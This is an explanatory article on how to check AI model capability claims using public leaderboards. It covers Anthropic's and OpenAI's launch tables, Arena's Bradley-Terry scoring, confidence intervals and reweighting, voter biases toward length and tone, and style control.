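# Checking AI capability claims with public leaderboards: Arena, LiveBench and Artificial Analysis

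## What a capability claim is and who checks it

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can do something, or does it better than other models. Most come from the companies that build the models, usually as a table of test results published on launch day. Readers can check these claims against public leaderboards, which are websites that each rank models from many companies by a single method. Three of the most widely used are Arena, LiveBench and Artificial Analysis.

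These models are mostly language models. A developer trains a language model to predict each next piece of text from what came before, using a very large body of text called its training set. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. People measure how well it does these things with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might be a thousand exam questions with an answer key, or a hundred faulty programs with a check for whether each repair works.

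### A launch table from November 2026

The American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The rows below come from a table of results on 14 benchmarks on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 5.5 is a cheaper Anthropic model, GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model, and Gemini 4 Carbon is Google's. An Elo score is a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess.

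| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1%, Xhigh effort | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1%, Medium effort |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3%, Mythos 5.2 | 67.6%, without safeguards | 61%, GPT-6 Cyber | — |
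| WANDR, relaxed score (web search) | 82.1% | 72.3% | — | — |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work, Elo) | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | 41.3%, High effort | 21.3% | 20.8% | — |

In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) found that one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of 15 lines of scores (AA-Briefcase takes up two lines). Nothing suggests that any of the figures is wrong, but a reader who wants to know whether Fable 5.2 is the best model for coding, or for anything else, still needs to know who ran each test, with which settings, and against which other models.

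The table does not make clear who ran the test for most of its cells. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, attributes all 14 rows to Anthropic's own measurements, but in its footnotes Anthropic marks only the robotics test as run internally. Anthropic also notes that each lab's CyScenarioBench scores come from tasks unique to that lab. The 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber therefore comes from different tasks than the 76.3% two columns to its left, and probably from OpenAI's own testing.

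The settings matter at least as much. Most current models have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium, high, xhigh or max, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. More effort takes more time, costs more money and usually, though not always, raises the score. Anthropic's table generally gives each model's result at its highest available effort, with exceptions marked in the cells. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, Anthropic compared Fable at Xhigh with Carbon at Medium. At Xhigh, Fable leads Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, by 3.6 points. At High, according to an Anthropic figure quoted by Vonk, Fable scores 45.3%, slightly below Opus 5.5's best result.

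Readers cannot tell from the table whether Anthropic handicapped Carbon by running it at Medium, which may have been its best setting on that test. Extra thinking can lower a score. Franzen reports, citing Anthropic's technical documentation, that Fable scored lower at Max effort than at Xhigh, while the average cost of a task rose from $6.72 at High to $44.70 at Max.

Effort is only one of the settings. Another is the harness, the software around the model, which includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, the limit on the number of steps and the handling of errors. A language model on its own takes in text or images and puts out text, so it needs a harness to do a task of any length. A good harness can greatly improve a weaker model's results. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed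 even with a harness that supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. A bare statement that a model "beat FireRed" would leave out how much help the harness gave it.

It can also be unclear which model a score belongs to. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access. In the cybersecurity and protein-design rows, the Fable column shows Mythos's score. An ordinary user who asks Fable such a question may get a reply from a less capable model, because the safeguards reroute many queries in those fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about the earlier Fable 5, points out that a score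 without the safeguards describes a model the public cannot use, while a score with them can go out of date because Anthropic can retune the safeguards at any time.

Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra has none on three (web search, protein design and the rediscovery of known software flaws). On those three, the new Claude model beat only other Claude models. Fable leads on six of the eight lines where both outside rivals have a score. That is still a strong result, though a smaller one than 13 out of 15.

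### How a correct figure can be a poor comparison

Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the GPT-6 Astra column in Anthropic's table was out of date. OpenAI also used a different selection of tests for its launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company put its new model 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work that is not in Anthropic's table. OpenAI noted that Fable's results on that test leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it.

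Both companies could report every number accurately and each still appear to have the best model. A developer can run many more tests than it publishes, and it has an interest in publishing those on which its model does well. It knows its own model's best settings better than it knows a competitor's. It can only compare against models that already exist, and sometimes only against scores that competitors have published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, noticed that Opus 5.5 still had the edge over Fable on GDPval-AA, another test missing from the launch table, and on the AA-Briefcase Elo line, which is in the table. In both cases a judge evaluates the finished work, so the scoring is less objective than on the other tests. If Anthropic had filled its table with tests of that kind, its most expensive public model might have looked like a poor purchase.

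A common measure helps here. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on the firm's own combined index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed OpenAI's claim that the new model led on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, where Fable had led in Anthropic's table the week before. OpenAI had also promised cleaner code, and Artificial Analysis found no gain over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents. The two statements can both be true, because cleaner code doesn't necessarily mean more finished tasks, but a buyer who had taken the announcement to mean "better at coding" would have been misled.

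### How benchmarks wear out

Even a test that everyone runs in the same way can stop being informative. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training set. Suppose a benchmark consists of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Within weeks, people post the problems and worked solutions online, and a developer who gathers text from the web in 2025 will probably collect them. The developer's next model may then score highly because it has seen the solutions, but do much worse on the 2025 competition, even though it is no harder. Outsiders can rarely inspect a training set, so they often cannot tell how much of a score comes from memory, and the developer may not know either.

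Saturation, by contrast, can come from real progress. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top, so it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in games they have never played and measures how efficiently they learn the rules, went from hard to nearly useless for ranking models in a matter of weeks. In the summer of 2026, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a leading score of 30.2%, from Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, and 7.8% for the next-best model. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 99.9%, along with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A later model can beat that ARC-AGI-3 score by at most a tenth of a point, and two models that both score 99% on it may still differ a great deal in ability.

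Commercial pressure makes benchmarks lose their usefulness faster. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. It can happen even if no test questions leak. A developer who knows that customers look at a certain coding benchmark can train a model on thousands of exercises in the same style, and the model will improve at that style faster than it improves at programming. Leaderboards are targets too, and some of the most serious criticism of them concerns what companies do to raise their rankings.

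### Three ways of checking

One way to avoid relying on a developer's choice of tests is to ask people which answer they prefer. On Arena, a user types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast by users who already know the names do not count towards the ranking. Arena converts the votes into ratings with a statistical model for paired comparisons and publishes separate rankings for text, web development, search, images, video and several other uses. It also publishes some of the prompts and votes. Arena hosts unreleased models under code names and makes its money by selling evaluations to companies, including model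 developers.

Because Arena's users bring their own prompts, there is no fixed answer key for a model to memorise. However, a vote records only which answer the user preferred. Someone who asks two models for a proof but cannot check it will vote on something else, such as tone, layout or apparent confidence.

That weakness was part of the case for a second approach, asking questions that the model cannot have seen and scoring the responses against known answers. Colin White of Abacus.AI, Samuel Dooley and colleagues at the company and several universities released LiveBench in June 2024. In the accompanying paper, *LiveBench*, they argue that human voters and AI judges both introduce significant biases and break down on hard questions. They drew their questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, added harder versions of tasks from older benchmarks,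 and had a program mark the answers. The team publishes a ranking across subjects such as mathematics, coding, reasoning and data analysis, and set out to add or update questions every month. It also released all the questions, the code and the models' answers. Anyone can therefore check the marking, but the questions need replacing because published ones can end up in later training sets. When the paper appeared, the top models scored below 70%.

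The remaining approach keeps the tests much as they are but changes who runs them. George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith founded Artificial Analysis, which began publishing comparisons in early 2024. The firm runs a common set of tests on every model it covers, and its homepage, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, lists each model's score, speed and cost per task. Its main score is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several evaluations on a scale from 0 to 100. It lists a model's effort levels as separate entries, so GPT-6 Astra has one score at low effort and another at max. In its tests of coding agents, it also names the harness. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), for instance, reports that Carbon at high effort in Google's Antigravity software scored 59 on the coding index, against 62 for Opus 5.5 at max effort in Anthropic's Claude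 Code. The three-point difference is therefore between two combinations of model and software.

The same article put Carbon first on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, also with 59, on 28 October 2026. Less than three weeks later, both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were ahead of it. The index was still at version 4.3 in September, with a different set of tests, so a score is hard to interpret without its date and version number.

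Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 5.2 at max effort a score of 65 on version 5.0.1 of its index, the highest of the 74 models compared. Three of the nine evaluations behind that score also appear, in the same versions, in Anthropic's launch table, and Artificial Analysis designed one of the three, AA-Briefcase. The page also has figures that Anthropic's table lacks. An average task on the index cost $26.54 and took Fable 44.1 minutes, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models.

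## How Arena turns votes into a score

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, first of 427 models on its text leaderboard, with a score of 1527. Arena calculated this score from 9.2 million votes on pairs of answers.

### The path of one vote

When a user types in a request, such as for help with a cover letter, Arena picks two models to answer it and calls the comparison a battle. At least one of the two must be open to the public, according to Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones get extra battles.

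The user can vote for the answer from either of the two unnamed models, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep talking to both models until one does better. The vote reveals the models' names, and Arena then draws two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes several filters that remove votes before Arena calculates the ranking. One removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name. These made up less than 4% of votes in July 2025. Another limits how many votes count on the most common prompts, so that thousands of people typing the same greeting do not sway the result. It removed about 10% of votes. Others are designed to detect careless or dishonest voters.

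Arena adds each vote that passes its checks to the record, and at the next update it recalculates every model's score from all the votes. The cover-letter vote can therefore slightly change the scores of models that weren't in the battle. Arena adds a new model to the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

### What a gap between two scores means

Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for its strength and predicts the result of a contest from the difference between two strengths. On Arena's scale the formula is:

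P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and A wins half the time. If A leads by 400 points, the odds are 10 to 1, so A wins about 91% of the time. The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are far smaller.

| Comparison on the text board | Lead | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1507 against 1505, early September 2026 | 2 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) against second-placed Gemini 4 Argon (1520), 22 November 2026 | 7 | 51.0% |
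| First place (1507) against twelfth (1489), early September 2026 | 18 | 52.6% |
| Carbon against twelfth-placed Muse Spark 1.3 (1498), 22 November 2026 | 29 | 54.2% |
| Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B (1305), a small IBM model, 22 November 2026 | 222 | 78.2% |

When two models are closely matched, a seven-point lead adds about one percentage point to the expected win rate. A user who compared Carbon with Argon a hundred times could expect to prefer Carbon about 51 times, a difference too small to notice in ordinary use. Even the small IBM model should win more than a fifth of its battles with the leader, because many prompts are easy enough for both models and people's tastes differ.

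### Fitting three models by hand

The formula calculates win rates from scores, but Arena starts with the battle results and has to work out the scores from them. For example, suppose three imaginary models, A, B and C, have 100 battles between each pair, with no ties.

| Pair | Result | Lead that would match it exactly | Win rate after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64–36 | 100 points | 62% |
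| B against C | 64–36 | 100 points | 62% |
| A against C | 70–30 | 147 points | 72% |

No set of scores can match all three results. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76 of their battles, but it won only 70. Arena therefore finds a compromise by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each result that occurred. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and Arena chooses the scores that make it as large as possible.

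There is a shortcut with this model, because at the best scores each AI model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 134 battles, B won 100 and C won 66. B won half its battles and A won as many as C lost, so B's score is halfway between theirs. A gap of 100 points on each side predicts 64 wins for A over B and 76 over C, or 140 in all, which is too many. A gap of 80 predicts about 133, which is slightly too few. A gap of 83 predicts 134, so A scores 83 points above B, and B scores 83 above C. The 300 results are about 1.8 times as probable with those scores as with gaps of 100.

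Arena's fitted scores account for the strength of each model's opponents. A plain win rate would be easier to calculate, but a model could get a higher one by being paired with weak opponents. The fitted scores also allow comparisons between models that have never been paired, as long as they have opponents in common.

The votes determine only the gaps between models' scores. Adding 500 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so Arena has to choose a reference point. It set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), a paper on how few votes it takes to change the leader. A developer's claim of "over 1500 on Arena" therefore means little without the date and the scores of competing models.

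The technical papers use the same formula with powers of e instead of powers of 10. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) describes the conversion to Arena's scale as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. With that multiplier, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 only if the formula uses powers of 10. If it uses powers of e, the multiplier should be about 174.

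### Why Arena gave up Elo ratings

People still often call these scores Elo ratings, and at first they were. Elo, a rating system from chess, updates ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. A constant called K scales the change.

Suppose two models start at 1,000 points, K is 32, and they play each other twice, winning once each. The first winner rises to 1,016, then drops to about 998.5 after losing the second game, while its opponent finishes at about 1,001.5. They have the same record, and the opponent is ahead only because its win came later.

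Elo gives more weight to recent games, which is sensible for chess players because those games are better evidence of their current strength. A language model usually stays the same until its developer replaces it. LMSYS, the research group where the site began, also had the complete record of votes, so it didn't need to update scores one game at a time. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that Elo ratings had varied considerably. The group first steadied them by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the results. In December 2023 it replaced this procedure with a single Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes, which gives the same scores whatever order the votes are in.

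The new method left the ranking almost unchanged. Its main benefit was a better estimate of uncertainty, since the shuffled Elo ratings had given margins that were too wide. The drawback, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, is that a batch score does not adapt to changing conditions as an online score such as Elo can, although it does settle on a stable value, which an online score never does.

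### What to do with a tie

Arena's Bradley-Terry fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so the predicted win rates above include half of the ties. Carbon's 51% against Argon does not mean 51% of voters would pick Carbon outright.

How ties are counted affects the gaps between scores. Suppose A beats B 50 times, loses 20 times and ties 30 times. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 65 wins out of 100, a lead of 108 points. If ties are left out, A has 50 wins out of 70, a lead of 159 points. Neither figure is more correct. They measure different things, since only the first reflects how often users saw no difference.

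Arena publishes rankings with and without tied votes. On a version of the text board from shortly before 22 November, scores ran from 1526 for first place to 1497 for tenth. On the matching board without ties, they ran from 1550 to 1514, and the leading models had about a quarter fewer votes. The same companies held the first eight places in the same order on both boards.

A tie may also be poor evidence that two models are equally good, since both can answer an easy question correctly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this on three sets of real battles, in which 30–40% of the results were ties. Rating systems that ignored the ties predicted the outcomes of battles 1–3% more accurately than systems that used them, despite having less data.

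### How sure the ranking is

Each score comes with a confidence interval, usually at the 95% level. This is the range of scores compatible with the votes Arena collected. A different million users would have voted slightly differently, and the interval shows how much the score could change because of that chance variation.

More votes shrink the margin of error, but slowly. When two models are evenly matched, a sample of 1,000 votes will usually give a win rate within about 3 percentage points of the true one. Each percentage point is worth seven points on Arena's scale, so the margin there is about 21 points. Halving it takes four times as many votes. The published margins roughly follow this rule. On the earlier Arena board, a model with 819 votes has a margin of ±21, one with 4,273 votes has ±10, and one with 84,375 votes has ±3.

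Arena used to calculate the intervals by bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the recorded votes, fitting the scores to each sample and measuring how much they vary. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same answer with much less computation. The formula is part of Arena-Rank, the free software package behind the leaderboards. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 1079.39 with a variance of 11.09. The square root of the variance is 3.33, and 1.96 times that is 6.5, so the 95% interval runs from 1072.86 to 1085.92.

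The package runs more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced, according to LMArena, and can also rank competitors other than language models, such as basketball teams. Anyone can use it to check Arena's method, but they can't reproduce the current leaderboard because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes.

To turn the intervals into ranks, Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is its place in the list of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank it could hold. There are two counting rules:

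- The best rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

These rows come from the same earlier version of the text board.

| Raw rank | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
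| 3 | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 23 | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
| 24 | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 |

The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's lower limit is above 1536, so its best rank is first. Two other models have upper limits above 1516, at 1527 and 1517, so its worst rank is third. (Arena's written rule for the worst rank leaves out the word "other". Taken literally, it would count the leader itself and give fourth place, which does not match the published spread.)

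The models in the last two rows have the same score, but one could rank anywhere from 13th to 34th, while the other, with about a tenth as many votes, could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th. If a developer announces "24th on Arena" in the first week after a launch, the model's rank may be quite different a month later, even if the model hasn't changed.

The spreads are cautious because they allow for one model's true score to be at the very top of its interval while all its competitors are at the bottom of theirs, which is unlikely. First and third place in the table are 15 points apart, with a margin of roughly ±12 on that difference, so the leader is probably better than the third model even though their spreads overlap. Arena counts any two models with overlapping spreads as tied. By that standard, the leader is also tied with fourth place because both could be third, even though their score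 intervals do not touch.

In another respect, the intervals are too narrow. Each has a 95% chance of containing its own model's true score, so on a board of 427 models, about 21 intervals should miss. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the site's statistics, points out that a ranking strictly needs wider intervals that hold for all the models at once. Neither kind of interval accounts for the possibility that Arena's users want different things than the leaderboard's readers do.

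### Correcting for unequal numbers of battles

Some models appear in far more battles than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of battles from January to March 2025. The busiest Google and OpenAI models each took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience.

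If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, extra battles would make a score more precise without moving it up or down. It does not fit the three-model example exactly, so the number of battles affects the scores there. Suppose A and C meet 1,000 times and A again wins 70%, while the other pairs still meet 100 times. The A–C result now carries the most weight in the compromise, and the gap between neighbouring models falls from 83 points to about 75, even though no win rate has changed.

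Reweighting removes this effect. Arena gives each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often battles of that kind occur. In the example, each A–C battle would count a tenth as much as the others, and the gap would return to 83. Reweighting also widens the interval, because many of the votes count for less. When Arena introduced an improved version of the scheme in July 2025, it warned that more models would be tied.

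Chiang and colleagues also proposed favouring the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. In their simulation, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate each pair's win rate to a set precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the rule, though leaving it out probably made little difference to the leaderboard, which depends on the scores.

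According to Arena's policy document, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how Arena chooses the pairs. Reweighting corrects for the imbalance in the example, but it cannot make up for battles that never took place or show how an old model would do on today's prompts.

### Testing the assumptions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model has a single strength against every opponent. In practice, a model's strength depends on the subject. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 53% of the time on film recommendations and 97% on programming games in Python. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of about 23 points and nearly 600 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate, but the difference is too large to be luck.

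An overall score is an average over whatever Arena's users happen to ask. On 22 November 2026, Carbon led by 7 points on the full text board but by only 1 point on the board for software and IT prompts, which had about a third of the votes (Arena, 2026). The narrower board is more useful for choosing a programming model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) goes further and argues for a small portfolio of models in place of a single ranking. Arena can also add terms to the fit to account for known influences on voters, such as answer length.

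A related assumption, called transitivity, is that if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This could fail if users preferred A to B for its writing, B to C for its reasoning, and C to A for its manner. The three models would then beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no list of scores could describe all three results.

The Bradley-Terry model also implies a stricter condition: A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and B beats C. The three imaginary models pass this test, since 70% is more than 64%, even though the formula predicts 76%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied the stricter test to choices made by language models. Every combination of model and dataset failed it by more than chance could explain, even with controls for the wording and order of the options. This is a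 reason for caution about rankings that use AI judges, but it is much weaker evidence about Arena, where the voters are people. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for circular results, for example in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

The battles must also connect all the models. If two groups of models had never been compared, directly or through shared opponents, the votes could not determine the gap between their scores. The same problem arises if one group won every battle against the other, because the best-fitting gap would then be infinite. Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with known strengths. When any two models could be paired, 2,000 battles recovered the correct order. When only a few pairings were allowed, the same number of battles put four of the seven in the wrong place.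 The simulation does not show that Arena's own data has split into unconnected groups. Each new model there is compared with current ones, most of which have been compared with earlier ones.

Stability is the hardest condition for Arena to meet. The fit treats a vote from 2023 and a vote from last week as answers to the same question, although the prompts have changed a great deal. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The mix shifted again in May 2026. Arena had been turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and that month it began to count the votes from them. Arena says these prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding.

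### What happens when a model leaves

Changes in prompts do more harm because Arena retires models, and retired models don't face the new prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped using 205 of 243 public models in battles without notifying their developers, while its official list of retired models included only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open models, whose weights anyone could download. But retirement was common in both groups, affecting about 88% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

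The researchers simulated the effect with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The prompts came mostly from the first task for 1,000 battles, then shifted towards the second for another 1,000. In one version all four models stayed, and in the other D left after the first 1,000 battles. D's departure changed the whole ranking. B kept its earlier wins over D and didn't face D after the prompts shifted towards the task at which D was better, so B ended up too high and D too low. Models A and C also moved, because their scores depended on the other two.

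The mechanism is real, and reweighting does not remove it, because D has no battles on the new prompts to weight. But the simulation does not establish how large the effect is on Arena. It used very large differences between tasks and only four models, so losing one removed a quarter of them.

A case from 2023 suggests that the distortion can be small. The March version of GPT-4 left Arena in late June, and the Bradley-Terry fit in December scored it at 1201, well above its June replacement at 1152. LMSYS suspected that the voters had changed, or that the March version had benefited from not being compared with newer models. It brought the March version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and the model's win rates held up. But this was only one model after a few months away, and some models on the 2026 board have been gone for years.

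After the criticism, LMArena promised to mark retired models more clearly, and according to its 2026 policy, a public list records all of them. These measures show readers which scores are old but do not update them. If a model is still available, Arena can discard its old votes and collect new ones. In July 2026 Arena did this for Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, where the model's scores now reflect only votes cast since July 1.

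## What human votes reward

The best reason to let users vote on answers to their own prompts is that hardly anyone else could judge some answers as well. Someone who asks two models for a cover letter, for example, knows the job, the employer and the tone they want. But the same person may vote just as readily on answers they cannot check, and both votes count equally.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked three expert annotators to judge 100 pairs of answers from models with web access that users had already voted on. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the users were not voting at random. The 32% disagreement is not the users' error rate, because many prompts had no single correct answer.

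### Errors that voters miss

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations. Most were about topics such as recipes, cities to visit, feelings or politics, and only 12 answers made factual claims. Nine of those had at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate for chatbots, but the cases show that whether voters notice errors depends heavily on what they already know.

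In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Citations can win votes even when they are irrelevant to the claims they accompany. In the search battles that Miroyan and colleagues studied, answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers used an AI model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285), so many voters apparently noticed the links without opening them.

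### A taste for length and cheerfulness

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, runs a rival arena inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models process. Answers that took longer to load also did better. Scale AI suspects that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought.

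Tone also affects votes. Arena had a Google model label answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative". Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be insulted. When Arena adjusted the scores for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to please voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

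These are associations, and a longer answer may win because it covers more of the question. But voters' tastes matter beyond the leaderboard, because developers can use votes to train reward models, which predict what people will prefer.

### How style control works

In August 2024, many users were puzzled that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high on Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation was the reason. It introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores.

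LMSYS counted four things in each answer: tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each battle, it then turned each pair of counts into a relative difference:

(count A − count B) / (count A + count B)

The result is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS put the four differences on a common scale, where one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between battles.

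The differences then go into the Bradley-Terry fit beside the models' strengths. With the coefficients that LMSYS found, the equation is:

log-odds that A wins = strength A − strength B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold

The fit estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together, again by maximum likelihood. It can separate them because the same model writes long answers to some prompts and short answers to others. If models generally win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', the fit attributes that part of their success to length. The published score uses only the strength, so it predicts how a model would do against a competitor whose answer had the same length and formatting.

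The length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning. Against an equally strong model, it would win about 56% of the time, the same as a model with a 43-point lead on Arena's scale. An increase of one standard deviation in lists has the same effect as a lead of about 5 points, and in bold text about 3.

These coefficients depend on which features are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers usually have more lists, so the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

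| Model (August 2024) | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The top model, ChatGPT-4o, stayed first on both boards. Much of the high ranking of GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had come from their writing style.

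Style control started as an optional view and later became a default, but on 26 August 2025 Arena removed it from the default ranking on the search board. Arena had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit while it studied the difference. In search battles analysed by Miroyan and colleagues, the length coefficient was 0.334 over all prompts but 0.156 for simple factual lookups, which suggests that a single correction for length would penalise long answers to lookups too heavily. Style control's four standard features also leave out citations, which mattered to search voters.

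Style control remained on the text board. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists it as the default view on 28 October 2026, so a recent text score that a developer quotes without further detail is probably style-controlled.

### Is style part of quality?

One objection is that headings and a clear layout make an answer more useful, so a ranking that removes their effect also removes some of the quality. The same objection applies to length. When LMSYS listed the method's limitations, it gave the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes a solution both longer and better.

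Arena has since accepted much of the objection. It wrote in July 2026 that rewarding style is not wrong, because a chat model has to communicate well. But it argues that polish can also hide errors, and that style control was an indirect way to deal with this. LMSYS had made the more modest argument that having both rankings lets readers see how much of a model's position comes from presentation.

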